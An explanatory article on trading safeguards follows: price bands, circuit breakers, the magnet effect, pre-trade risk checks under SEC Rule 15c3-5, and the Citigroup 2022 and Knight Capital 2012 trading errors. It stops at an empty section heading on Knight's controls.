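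Suppose a fund's program mistakenly sends an order to sell 100,000 shares of the $50 stock at any price, and the checks at the fund's broker miss it. Buyers want 8,000 shares at prices between $47.50 and $50, and others have left bids as low as $30. Without a band, the order would trade all the way down to $30. With the band, the fund sells 8,000 shares and stops at $47.50. Depending on the type of order, the exchange then either cancels the rest of the order or offers the remaining 92,000 shares at $47.50, according to the *Limit Up/Down FAQ* from the exchange company Cboe.

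If the fund offers the shares at the bottom of the band, that becomes the lowest asking price in the market, and the stock enters a *limit state* for up to 15 seconds. If the fund notices and cancels the offer, or buyers take all 92,000 shares, trading continues. If the offer is still there after 15 seconds, the exchange where the stock is listed pauses trading everywhere for five minutes. The same process applies when the highest bid reaches the top of the band.

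The 15-second wait before a pause filters out many false alarms. In 2025 stocks entered a limit state 97,195 times, and 10,763 pauses followed, about one for every nine limit states and an average of 43 per trading day. Limit states rose 29% from 2024, and pauses rose 22%. About 65% of the pauses were in Tier 2 company stocks priced at $3 or more, which make up 41% of the securities covered.

### Reopening at a new price

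A paused stock reopens with an auction on its listing exchange. The exchange collects buy and sell orders during the pause, then looks for a single price at which they match. Other exchanges cannot trade the stock until the auction has taken place, unless a technical fault prevents the listing exchange from reopening it.

The auction also has a price limit, called a collar. For a stock that paused at the bottom of its band, the collar's lower limit starts 5% below the price that caused the pause and falls by the same dollar amount every five minutes until the stock can reopen. If the stock paused at $47.50, the lowest possible reopening price is about $45.13 after five minutes, $42.75 after ten and $40.38 after fifteen.

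Suppose the fund in the example never notices its mistake, and its 92,000 shares go into the auction. After five minutes, buyers have bid for 30,000 shares at $46 and another 62,000 at $44. The highest price that would sell all the shares is $44, which is below the collar, so the auction continues for another five minutes. If nothing changes, the stock then reopens at $44. But the delay gives other investors time to notice that the stock is cheap. If bids at $46 reach 92,000 shares, it reopens at $46.

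The collar slows the fall without preventing it. If the company really has lost a third of its value, the collar keeps widening until the stock can trade at the lower price. If a stock paused late in the day has not reopened by 3:50 p.m., it does not trade again until the closing auction at 4 p.m.

### Cancelling trades after the fact

Exchanges can also cancel *clearly erroneous* trades, which are trades made at obviously wrong prices. This older remedy is a sanity check after the trade, and it has a drawback that a check beforehand avoids. A trader who buys underpriced shares often sells something similar at the same moment to lock in the gain. If the exchange cancels the purchase an hour later, the trader is left with the sale and may lose money undoing it. Traders who fear this have less reason to buy when prices fall sharply, which is when their buying is most useful.

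Price bands and the cancellation of erroneous trades have sometimes conflicted. Cboe's guidelines for erroneous trades set thresholds of 10% for stocks up to $25, 5% for those between $25 and $50, and 3% for those above $50. A $60 stock in Tier 1 has a band from $57 to $63, so a trade at $57.50 is inside the band but more than 3% from $60. SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms, complained to the SEC that exchanges were cancelling trades inside the bands for this reason, and wanted all such trades to stand. Cboe's rules exclude trades in a reopening auction from review, so those trades stand.

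### How well the bands work

*"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017), a paper by SEC staff, compares how often pauses and cancelled trades occurred under the bands and under the earlier pause rule. Pauses became less common in Tier 1 and more common in Tier 2. The number of cancelled trades did not fall, a poor result for a system meant to prevent erroneous prices.

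Part of the explanation may be a faulty reference price. If a stock opened without a trade, the system used the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest offer, which can be far apart early in the morning. Suppose a Tier 2 stock closed at $20, and the first quotes of the day are a bid of $10 and an offer of $21. The midpoint is $15.50, so with the 20% band that then applied at the open, the highest permitted price is $18.60. Buyers willing to pay yesterday's price can't trade at it, and they push the stock into a pause. In July 2016 the exchanges switched to using the previous day's close, and pauses dropped significantly. The paper's data come from before the change.

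Other studies were more favorable to the bands. A second paper by SEC staff found, with some of its methods, that the bands reduced brief extreme price swings compared with the old rule. The exchanges' assessment found fewer cases of a single stock having six or more trades cancelled in a day. That does not contradict Moise and Flaherty, since the bands could have prevented clusters of bad trades while scattered ones continued. The mismatch in thresholds also kept the number of cancelled trades up, because a trade within the band could still be cancelled. But all of these studies compare one period with another, and markets differ from year to year for many reasons besides the rules.

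The worst day for the bands was 24 August 2015, when prices fell rapidly at the open. Stocks paused, reopened at inaccurate prices, hit the band and paused again. At the time, trading could resume before the listing exchange had held an auction, so the orders that might have produced a sensible price were not all in one place. The compulsory auction and the widening collars, in force since November 2017, were introduced to fix this.

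A scheduled narrowing of the bands made the recovery that day harder. At the time, all bands were twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of trading, until 9:45 a.m. A $50 stock that could trade up to $55 at 9:44 could trade only up to $52.50 a minute later. If it was recovering from a fall and buyers were bidding $53, the narrower band forced a pause even though nothing had happened to the stock. Over a longer period, more than 21% of all limit states and pauses came in the five minutes after the bands narrowed.

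In February 2020, exchanges stopped doubling the width of price bands at the market open. Their analysis of past data suggested that the number of stocks entering a limit state in the first 15 minutes might rise from 1.3 to 5.5 a day, but they expected traders to adjust their quotes to the narrower bands. The SEC accepted the risk. In its view, wide bands let people trade at prices far from a stock's real value, but narrow bands interrupt the trading that establishes that value.

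Price bands may still be too wide for funds. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Third Amendment* (2023) sets out a proposal by the exchanges to move nearly all exchange-traded products to the 5% band. The exchanges tested the proposal by applying 5% bands to past prices of Tier 2 funds and identifying every trade that fell between those bands and the real ones. They also showed that the quotes of ordinary Tier 2 funds moved slightly less from second to second than those of Tier 1 stocks, so the wider band had no obvious purpose. The annual report for 2025 still describes the old tiers.

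### Bands for the night

American exchanges plan to start trading overnight, when there are fewer buyers and sellers, so a single order can move a price further. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approves price bands for the hours from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., which the exchanges expect to introduce on 6 December 2026.

The night bands are fixed for the whole session, because a five-minute average is of little use when a stock may not trade for an hour. They are based on the official close at 4 p.m. and the last trade before 7:45 p.m., since companies often publish news in between. The lower limit is 20% below the lower of the two prices, and the upper limit is 20% above the higher. If a stock closes at $50 and falls to $45 after a disappointing announcement, it can trade overnight between $36 and $60. The distance is at least $3 for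 any stock that closed at $1 or more, so a $10 stock can trade between $7 and $13.

Trading does not pause automatically at night. The listing exchange may halt a stock, but the stock stays closed until the overnight session ends, since an auction at 2 a.m. might attract almost no traders. The order ends the bands at 4 a.m. so that they do not restrict prices when companies report earnings before the market opens. Nasdaq will apply its rules on clearly erroneous trades at night, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves Nasdaq Rule Change to Extend Trading*.

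### Halting the whole market

A fall that affects every stock at once has its own circuit breaker, which compares the S&P 500 with its previous closing value. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), from the New York Stock Exchange, gives the thresholds. If the index closed at 6,000 the day before, they work as follows:

| Fall from previous close | Index level | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
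|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (Level 1) | 5,580 | Trading stops for at least 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 13% (Level 2) | 5,220 | Trading stops for at least 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 20% (Level 3) | 4,800 | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

Each of the lower levels can halt trading only once a day, so after a halt at 7%, the market can fall without another halt until the total loss reaches 13%. The cutoff at 3:25 p.m. presumably exists because a later halt would leave too little time to reopen before the close. During a halt, traders can still cancel their orders, and the exchange collects new ones for the reopening auctions.

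Exchanges introduced trading halts after the crash of October 1987, and the history of these halts shows how a fixed limit can go out of date. The original 1988 rules stopped trading when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large companies, fell by 250 points and again at 400 points, which were then falls of 12% and 19%. By July 1996 share prices had risen so much that the same limits represented falls of only 4.5% and 7%, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022). The exchanges raised the limits to 350 and 550 points in 1997, but this was not enough. On 27 October that year, trading stopped after a 350-point fall of 4.5%. It resumed 30 minutes later, and the index quickly reached the 550-point limit, a total fall of about 7%. The industry thought neither fall had justified a halt.

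The exchanges then changed to percentages, at first 10%, 20% and 30%. In the flash crash of 2010 the market fell 9%, which was not enough to trigger a halt. The present thresholds of 7%, 13% and 20% followed in 2012, along with the change to the S&P 500, and exchanges now recalculate the index levels every day instead of every quarter.

A 2011 notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, calls the halts a "speed bump" for very rapid falls. They are meant to give people time to learn what has happened and find buyers for what others want to sell, and were never meant to keep the market from reaching a new price level. *Critical Market Crashes* adds that brokers need time to reach their clients for instructions and extra deposits. It also notes that some of the countries with the strictest circuit breakers in 1987, including France, Switzerland and Israel, had some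 of the largest losses. This is weak evidence against halts, because those markets may have fallen further for other reasons.

### March 2020

The S&P 500 did not reach the 2012 thresholds for almost eight years. Then, as the pandemic spread, it fell 7% on four days in March 2020, triggering a halt each time. Three of the halts came near the start of the day, including the one on 16 March, which came one second after the open. After trading resumed, the index fell further on all four days, to a low of 8.01% below the previous close on the 9th, 9.58% on the 12th, 12.18% on the 16th and 9.83% on the 18th.

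The halts worked mechanically, with some exceptions in related markets. More than 9,000 stocks and funds stopped trading in time, and on each day every stock in the S&P 500 had reopened within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. About 5,000 trades in options (contracts whose value depends on a share price) went through after the halts had begun, and the exchanges cancelled them. Some futures also traded for a minute after a halt began.

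It is harder to tell whether the halts calmed traders. A working group of exchanges and industry advisers found that quotes were less volatile after the halts and concluded that the halts had helped. The SEC called the evidence inconclusive, with good reason. Three halts came so soon after the open that there was no earlier trading that day to compare with. Prices usually swing most in the first minutes of the day and settle later, even without a halt. In some smaller stocks, volatility rose after trading resumed. The SEC was more confident that the halts had done no harm, since the opening and reopening auctions together handled about as many shares as opening auctions had in January 2020. In 2022 it made the rules permanent and required regular tests and a report within six months of any future halt.

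### The magnet effect

Critics argue that a trading halt can cause the fall it is meant to interrupt. Suppose an investor has borrowed money to buy shares, and the market is down 5%. She would keep her shares if she knew she could sell at any time. But if trading may stop at 7%, she could be stuck with her shares and her debt while the news gets worse, so she sells now. Other investors with debts do the same, and their selling pushes the market down 7%, which triggers the halt. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

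*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of a market with a trading halt. In the model, as the price nears the threshold that triggers the halt, trading surges and volatility rises sharply, which makes the price more likely to reach the threshold. Large falls also become more likely relative to large rises. An earlier version by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) found that the halt lowers share prices in general. The published paper reports that market data support the model's predictions.

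The best-known case is China's circuit breaker of January 2016, which stopped trading for 15 minutes when the market fell 5% and closed it for the day at 7%. It halted trading on two of its first four days, 4 and 7 January, and regulators then abolished it. The thresholds were low for a volatile market, and they were close together. After the 5% halt, a further fall of two percentage points would close the market for the day, so anyone who needed to sell had good reason to hurry. In the American system, the second level is six points beyond the first, and the third, which closes the market for the day, is another seven points beyond that.

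In 2016 a subcommittee advising the SEC recommended raising the first US threshold from 7% to 10%, citing evidence from China that selling pressure had increased as the market approached 7%. The working group on the March 2020 halts later argued that neither US threshold had drawn the index toward it, because the index had kept falling after each halt and settled at levels unrelated to 7% or 13%. The SEC kept both thresholds.

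That argument is stronger for the 13% threshold than for the 7% one. On 16 March the index came within a percentage point of 13% and turned back, which is evidence against a strong pull, though from a single day. What the market does after a halt at 7% cannot show whether the approaching halt sped up the selling. Days on which the index fell at least 6% are more useful for that. There were five between 2013 and the time of the study, all in March 2020, and on four of them the fall reached 7%. On the fifth, 11 March, it stopped at 6.07%. These days do not prove a magnet effect either, because the market was falling hard anyway and one halt came too early for anyone to sell in anticipation during the session.

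Limits on single stocks have been studied more, with mixed results. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) is about a calming effect, the opposite of a magnet effect, and calls the earlier evidence on price limits controversial. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares a falling market to a bank run, with people selling because they expect others to sell first. In theory, a halt might break that chain, although the paper calls circuit breakers "ill-understood and understudied".

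If the magnet effect exists, a different trigger could weaken it. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes halting trading when volatility, rather than price, passes a set level. With a price trigger, investors can see how far the index is from a 7% fall and sell before it gets there. A volatility trigger gives them no particular price to sell ahead of, and in the paper's model the side effects are smaller. But investors would find such a rule harder to follow, and a steady fall might never trigger a halt.

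### Nine halts in Seoul

South Korea used its market-wide halt more often in 2026 than in all previous years combined. The halt on 7 July was the sixth of the year for the KOSPI, the main Korean index, and the 12th ever, according to India Infoline's *Kospi Plunges Over 8%, Triggers Circuit Breaker* (2026). The Korea Times' *Tech rout triggers trading halt for KOSPI stocks for 20 minutes* (2026) reported that the year's total had reached nine by 15 October.

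The Korean rule applies when the index has been at least 8% below the previous close for a minute, with further levels at 15% and 20%. Trading stops for 20 minutes, followed by a ten-minute auction, according to UA.News' *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%* (2026). Traders can cancel orders during the halt but not enter new ones. Korea also has an earlier and milder measure, the *sidecar*, which holds back sell orders from automated index trading for five minutes and does not affect other trading.

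On 15 October the KOSPI opened 5.59% down. UA.News' *South Korea's Kospi falls 8%; halts triggered on Kospi and Kosdaq* reported that the sidecar was triggered at 9:07 a.m. and the full halt at 12:38 p.m. The index took more than three hours to fall the last two and a half percentage points to the halt threshold, which does not look like a rush to sell before the halt. It closed 7.57% down, slightly above the level of the halt. Between the close on 6 July and that day, the index lost 31%. The halts did not stop the decline, but they are only meant to slow trading.

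So many halts call the 8% threshold into question. An 8% fall was rare when the KOSPI had halted six times in its history, but in 2026 it happened almost monthly. Tunisia's limits are much tighter. Its exchange stops trading for an hour after a 3% fall and for the rest of the day after 5%, and it closed early on 28 July 2026, according to allAfrica's *Tunis Exchange Halts Trading After Market Drop Triggers Circuit Break*. The two-point gap between its limits is the same as in China's abandoned rule.

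A national halt also stops trading only in its own country. American funds that hold Korean shares can still be traded while the Seoul market is halted, and their prices may then drift from the value of those shares.

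## Checks on orders before they reach the market

A price band limits the damage from a mistaken order only after the order has reached the exchange and started to trade. The firm that sends the order can stop it earlier, and in the United States the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the SEC adopted in November 2010, requires the firm to try. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) sets out the rule, the industry's objections and the agency's replies.

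### Naked access

Only brokers and dealers can be members of an American stock exchange, so everyone else has to trade through one of them. *Market access* means the ability to trade on an exchange as a member, or on a private trading venue as a subscriber. A broker that runs a private venue also has market access if it lets customers who are not brokers trade there.

Brokers let some fast-trading customers avoid the delay of passing orders through the broker's computers by sending them straight to the exchange under the broker's identification code. This was called *sponsored access*, or *naked access* if nobody checked the orders before they reached the exchange. The SEC cited an estimate that naked access made up 38% of daily trading in American shares. The broker was legally responsible for every trade under its code, but it might not know what a customer was doing until afterwards. Some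 brokers relied on the customer's assurance that it had controls.

Trading programs could already send more than 1,000 orders a second. The SEC calculated that if a faulty one sent orders averaging 300 shares at $20, and nobody noticed for two minutes, it would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Smaller accidents had already happened. In September 2008, mistaken orders from a single firm cut Google's share price by as much as 93%. A year later, the broker Southwest Securities announced a quarterly loss of $6.3 million after another broker trading through it far exceeded its credit limits.

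Some brokers refused to offer naked access because of the risk. The SEC thought competition could force them to offer it anyway, since customers who wanted speed could go elsewhere.

### What the rule requires

The rule covers trades that a broker makes for its customers and for itself. The broker must set a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for its own trading, and its computers must reject any order that would take the total past the limit. They must also reject apparent duplicates and orders whose price or size suggests an error. Other checks enforce trading rules that already existed, such as the ban on trading a halted stock. The checks must run automatically before an order reaches the exchange, a requirement that ended naked access.

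The credit and capital limits apply to the total across orders, so a broker that checks only single orders breaks the law. "Where appropriate", the broker must also set narrower limits, for example on one stock or one industry. Deutsche Bank complained that this requirement was vague and that a firm could break it without knowing. The SEC kept the wording and said each broker should judge from its own business and customers whether it needs narrower limits.

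### One order, step by step

Suppose a broker gives a small hedge fund a credit limit of $10 million. So far today the fund has bought $6.5 million of shares, and it has another $2.4 million of buy orders waiting at exchanges. Its program now sends an order for 20,000 shares of a stock quoted at $40, at a price of no more than $40.10, so the order could cost $802,000. The rule leaves the exact settings and their sequence to the broker. It might check the order like this:

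| Check | Broker's setting | This order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Approved account, no halt or restriction on the stock | Approved account, stock trading normally | Pass |
| Price | Within 5% of the quoted price | $40.10 against a quote of $40 | Pass |
| Size | At most 25,000 shares and $1 million | 20,000 shares, $802,000 | Pass |
| Duplicates | At most three identical orders in a second | First | Pass |
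| Credit | At most $10 million, including open orders | $8,900,000 + $802,000 = $9,702,000 | Pass |

The order goes to the exchange. If the program sends the same order again a moment later, it passes the duplicate check, which allows three, but fails the credit check because the total would be $10,504,000.

Each check catches errors that the others miss. The SEC gives the example of a trader who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 and types 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a limit on order value treats them the same, but a price check rejects the mistaken one. A program stuck in a loop can keep sending orders of a normal size at a normal price, and only the duplicate and credit checks will stop it.

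Duplicate orders are hard to define, because some traders send many similar orders on purpose. The New York Stock Exchange asked the SEC to drop the requirement to check for them or let brokers set reasonable standards. The SEC kept the requirement but agreed that the check can be looser for a high-speed trader than for ordinary investors.

### Why open orders count

The hedge fund's total includes $2.4 million of orders that have not yet traded. Goldman Sachs proposed counting only completed trades and having the broker block new orders and cancel open ones once those trades had passed the limit. The SEC refused, because a fast program can build up a large exposure in seconds.

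In the $720 million example, orders leave at a rate of $6 million a second. With a $10 million limit and a count that includes each order as it goes out, the program has to stop in less than two seconds. If the count includes only completed trades, and news of those arrives 30 seconds late, the overshoot rule gives

$$\$10\text{ million} + \$6\text{ million} \times 30 = \$190\text{ million}.$$

Counting every open order in full can also make a limit too loose, because some strategies cancel most of their orders. A firm that posts $50 million of buy orders and usually buys $2 million of shares would need a $50 million limit to operate, far more than its real trading requires. The SEC therefore lets brokers discount open orders using a reasonable model of how many are likely to trade. The broker has to keep checking the model and correct it when it is wrong.

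The discount is least reliable in a sudden crash, because the model behind it is based on ordinary days, when most buy orders go unfilled. In a crash, sellers may fill all of them within seconds, and the firm would then owe $50 million rather than $2 million. A broker can reduce this risk by discounting less than the model suggests, or by adding a second limit on the full value of open orders.

A broker can also divide a customer's credit limit among exchanges. In the SEC's example, a customer who trades on five exchanges has a $1 million limit, with $200,000 at each. The broker cannot raise the limit at one exchange even if the customer has unused credit at the others. This keeps the total within $1 million even if the five systems share no information, but a customer who trades on only one exchange can use just a fifth of the limit.

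### Justifying a threshold

The rule gives no figures for credit or capital limits. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) says the choice is a matter of reasonable business judgment, but that a broker should be ready to show why it chose a particular amount, how that amount meaningfully limits its exposure, and how it checks that the amount is still right. In the 2010 release, the SEC said it expected brokers to look into a customer's business, finances and trading patterns, and to document the decision.

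Suppose the hedge fund usually buys $4 million of shares a day and has never bought more than $7 million. A $10 million limit leaves room for an unusually busy day, and the broker can justify it from the fund's trading record. A $500 million limit would also be preset and automatic, but no plausible day's trading would come near it, so the broker would struggle to show that it limits anything. If the fund loses half its money, the broker should lower the limit even if the fund's trading habits have not changed.

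The staff also said that quotes from *market makers*, firms that continuously offer to buy and sell a stock, count as orders and need the same checks. Orders that a trader types by hand need them too. Manual checks are enough only for orders that people handle entirely without electronics, such as one that a floor broker takes by phone and trades from a paper ticket.

### Who controls the limits

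The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of the checks. It can buy the software or use an exchange's tools, but only the broker can decide to change the settings, and it must be able to monitor the checks in real time. It cannot use software that the customer designed or maintains. The Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds, argued that customers' technology can be as good as anyone's. The SEC accepted that some customers have sophisticated systems but did not want them policing themselves. Customers can add tighter limits of their own.

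The one exception is when a broker's customer is another broker with customers of its own. The first broker may see only the combined trading, while the second knows each investor. The first can give the second a written contract to do some of the legal checks, such as watching for manipulation. The first broker remains responsible for those checks and has to review the second's work, and it cannot hand over the credit limits or the checks for errors.

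At least once a year the broker must review how well its checks work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. One broker objected that chief executives are rarely experts in computerized controls and would have to hire consultants. The SEC replied that specialists would do most of the work and estimated that the chief executive would need five hours a year. It valued each hour at $4,055, which made the chief executive's time about two-thirds of the estimated cost of the annual review. Certification gives the chief executive, who controls the budget, a reason to ask whether the controls work, though it doesn't prove that they do.

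### Cost, duplication and the role of exchanges

The SEC estimated that the average broker would spend $51,000 on technology at the start and $47,300 a year to maintain it. Brokers thought this far too low, and their own estimates ran from $500,000 to more than $2 million a year. The SEC answered that its figure was an average, and that 95% of firms would only need to upgrade their existing systems. It estimated that building a system from scratch would cost about $270,000, well below the brokers' lowest estimate. The SEC conceded that the checks would slow orders down and might reduce trading, but considered the protection worth it.

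Several critics thought the rule went too far by covering firms that trade for themselves or handle orders in the traditional way, since they saw the danger in naked access. The SEC replied that faulty software and typing errors can happen at any firm, and that careful firms would have little to change. Later events support the SEC's point about errors. The first case under the rule, over Knight Capital's loss in 2012, concerned the firm's own software, and one of Citigroup's own traders entered the $444 billion basket in London.

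The SEC did accept one complaint about duplicated checks. Exchanges sometimes use a broker to pass an order on to another exchange with a better price. That order has already been through one broker's checks, so the SEC exempted the second broker from most of the rule when it is only fulfilling the exchange's legal duty to find the better price. The second broker must still check for wrong prices, wrong sizes and duplicate orders, because its own software could introduce new errors.

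Other firms wanted exchanges to do the checking, since an exchange could treat all its orders alike and no broker would gain speed by checking less. The SEC welcomed checks by exchanges as an addition but left the duty with brokers. This seems right for credit limits, because a customer may trade on a dozen exchanges and each receives only some of the orders. The case for checking at the exchange is stronger for prices, because those checks need only the order and the current quote.

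### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) records what each of Citigroup's checks did on 2 May 2022. A trader meant to sell a $58 million basket of shares to offset part of a client's trade. A tool for building such baskets was unavailable, so the trader entered the order by hand. The trader typed 58 million into the wrong field, which made it an order to sell 58 million units of a share index, each worth more than $7,600.

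One field on the screen should have exposed the mistake by showing the value of the basket. But the data feed with the index price was down, so the software used a price of −1 and the field showed −58 million. The trader expected to see 58 million and continued. Other fields showed the correct value, but the trader did not check them.

The missing price also weakened the most useful warning. A soft limit of $100 million on the whole basket triggered, but it produced only a message that the value could not be found. The trader would have had to scroll to the bottom of a list of 711 messages to read it, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms. After the trader overrode the warnings, a second, much shorter pop-up gave the correct total for what remained of the basket, about $196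 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". So a clear message might not have been enough either, at least for someone who had just dismissed hundreds of others.

The hard blocks applied to single stocks, with limits of $2 billion and 200 million shares. They removed 58 of the 349 stocks. But 349 orders of just under $2 billion each would come to almost $700 billion, so these blocks put no practical limit on the basket's total value. Citigroup's New York desk first installed a hard block on the total in 2013, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion, but nobody had extended it to London. Another hard block rejected any order for more than 95% of a stock's average daily trading, but it covered only orders sent directly to exchanges, not those sent through the algorithm. The FCA found that either of these two blocks, had it applied, would have cancelled the whole basket.

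| What happened | Stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped | 58 | $248 billion |
| Algorithm system rejected, because of closed markets or missing data | 7 | $7 billion |
| Algorithm system suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Free to trade until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Only $1.4 billion of shares had been sold when the trader cancelled, because the algorithm was spreading the sales over the day. One of the algorithm's checks suspended the order for a stock once the stock's price had moved by a set percentage since the order arrived. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody had reviewed it since. On 2 May the check suspended only eight orders.

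People missed the error as well. The team that normally watched the algorithm was on leave, and the team covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. As European markets fell, the covering team called other trading desks and searched the newswires for the cause. A third team's software filtered out nearly all the alerts, and its warning e-mail went out 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders.

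An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined the bank £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. This was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), a barristers' chambers one of whose members advised the regulator.

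The PRA fined Citigroup for failings going back to 2018, and had warned the firm about its trading controls more than once. In an earlier incident in May 2018, a client wanted Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, so the two orders would cancel out. The exchange rejected both for exceeding its limit of €20 million an order. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent the first part, for 2 million shares, with no limit on the price. The sale never went out. The purchase pushed up the closing price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. The exchange's limit worked, but staff then had to fix two linked orders in a hurry.

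The PRA also found that traders had changed a maximum order value in one system 985 times in about a year without the required approval, so it was not a hard limit for them. Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time but never followed an order through all of them, a test that could have revealed the gaps between them.

Within two weeks Citigroup had added a $4 billion hard block on baskets in London, cut the limit on each stock to $250 million and restored the 5% price check. The $4 billion block would have stopped the error of 2 May, but it is about 69 times the $58 million the trader meant to sell. If a trader typed one extra zero, the resulting $580 million basket would probably still trigger only soft warnings. The desk cannot set the block close to $58 million because it also handles client trades of more than $1 billion.

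### Europe's list of checks and the kill switch

The British rules that Citigroup broke follow the wording of MiFID II, the European Union's 2014 directive on financial markets. Since 2018, firms that trade by algorithm have also had to follow a more detailed EU regulation, Delegated Regulation 2017/589. The SEC requires "reasonably designed" controls and leaves most of the details to brokers, while the EU regulation lists them. A firm must limit the price, value and number of shares of each order, and the number of messages it sends to the exchange. It must count every order toward its limits as soon as the order is sent. The regulation also requires the limit on repeated executions that FIA only recommends.

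The American rule, unlike the EU regulation, covers brokers that use no algorithms, but it leaves out futures. The EU regulation is stricter about overrides. If a firm still wants to send an order that a check has blocked, risk staff must verify it and a designated person must authorize it. The exception can apply only to that trade and only in exceptional circumstances. A trader who clicks past a pop-up does not meet that standard. ESMA's guidance of February 2026 is similarly strict and treats hard blocks as mandatory.

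Unlike Rule 15c3-5, the EU regulation also requires a kill switch that lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its open orders on any or all of the exchanges it uses. Exchanges have their own version for a member whose systems have failed and that cannot cancel its own orders.

At 9:07 the Citigroup trader saw that the desk had sold about $800 million more in shares than it held and the figure was rising fast. It took several attempts to cancel the orders, and sales stopped at 9:10:30. If the algorithm had sold roughly $800 million by 9:07, it sold another $600 million in the next few minutes, while the trader was finding the error and trying to cancel.

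A kill switch cannot undo trades, so Citigroup still had to deal with the $1.4 billion of shares it had sold by mistake. A kill switch also helps only if somebody knows which orders to cancel, so the EU regulation requires a firm to be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind every order it sends. Citigroup's monitoring system linked the alerts to a single desk and trader, but the staff on duty did not at first connect the fall in the market with one of the firm's own orders.

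## Knight Capital's 2012 loss and the limits that were missing

Knight Capital was a New Jersey broker and market maker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 its faulty software sent millions of unwanted orders in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The account that received the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent the orders. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the first case under the market access rule, gives the fullest account. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

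### An old program on one server

Knight sent many of its orders to exchanges through a program called SMARS, which split a customer's order, the *parent order*, into smaller *child orders*. For an order to buy 300 shares, it might send three child orders of 100.

One part of SMARS, called Power Peg, counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter, which had been a hard limit on every order, to an earlier point in SMARS and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. Without the counter, Power Peg would keep sending child orders indefinitely after the parent order was complete, and nobody noticed the defect for seven years.

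In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was about to start a program for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote new SMARS code so that its customers could take part. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, but it reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Setting the flag to "yes" would start the new function on a server with the new code, but it would start Power Peg on a server with the old code.

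SMARS ran on eight servers. From 27 July, Knight copied the new code to a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work, and nobody checked it.

### The morning of 1 August

At about 8:01 a.m., when SMARS processed some orders meant for pre-market trading, one of Knight's systems began sending e-mails that named SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

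After the open, SMARS handled the customer orders for the exchange's new program. Seven servers processed them correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which sent child orders in rapid succession without stopping. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this on to SMARS.

Knight's technology staff looked for the cause while SMARS was still trading. They searched eight sets of software before they found it, according to Financial Advisor's *Knight Trading Loss Linked to Dormant Software*, which relied on unnamed sources. In one attempt at a fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Removing new code is a standard response to a bad software update, but only this code was keeping Power Peg switched off, so new orders carrying the flag now started Power Peg on those servers too.

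*Nanex* (2012), a blog post quoting the market-data firm of that name, records that the firm's alarms went off for hundreds of stocks at 9:30 and that several stocks had more than 100 trades a second. An outsider could therefore tell almost immediately from public data that something was wrong, though not who was responsible.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, 212 small customer orders had led to more than 4 million trades, or about 19,000 per customer order, for more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 of the stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion short, meaning that it sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them later. These positions totaled about $6.65 billion, or about $31 million per customer order.

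The trading also moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%. Knight then had to sell what it had bought and buy back what it had sold, probably at worse prices. INSEAD Knowledge's *Knight Capital Group* calls this a fire sale. According to Knight Capital Group's *Knight Capital reports $389.9 million loss on technology glitch*, the trading loss was $457.6 million, and $3.5 million in professional fees brought the total to $461.1 million. The trading loss was about 6.9% of the $6.65 billion in positions.

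The market's own safeguards did little to help Knight. SEC chair Mary Schapiro said that single-stock circuit breakers had limited the effect on the market, according to CMS (2012). But IEEE Spectrum's *“Technology Issue” Roils Stock Market* reported that the exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks. Knight had to keep the rest of its mistaken trades.

### Why Knight's controls did not stop the orders

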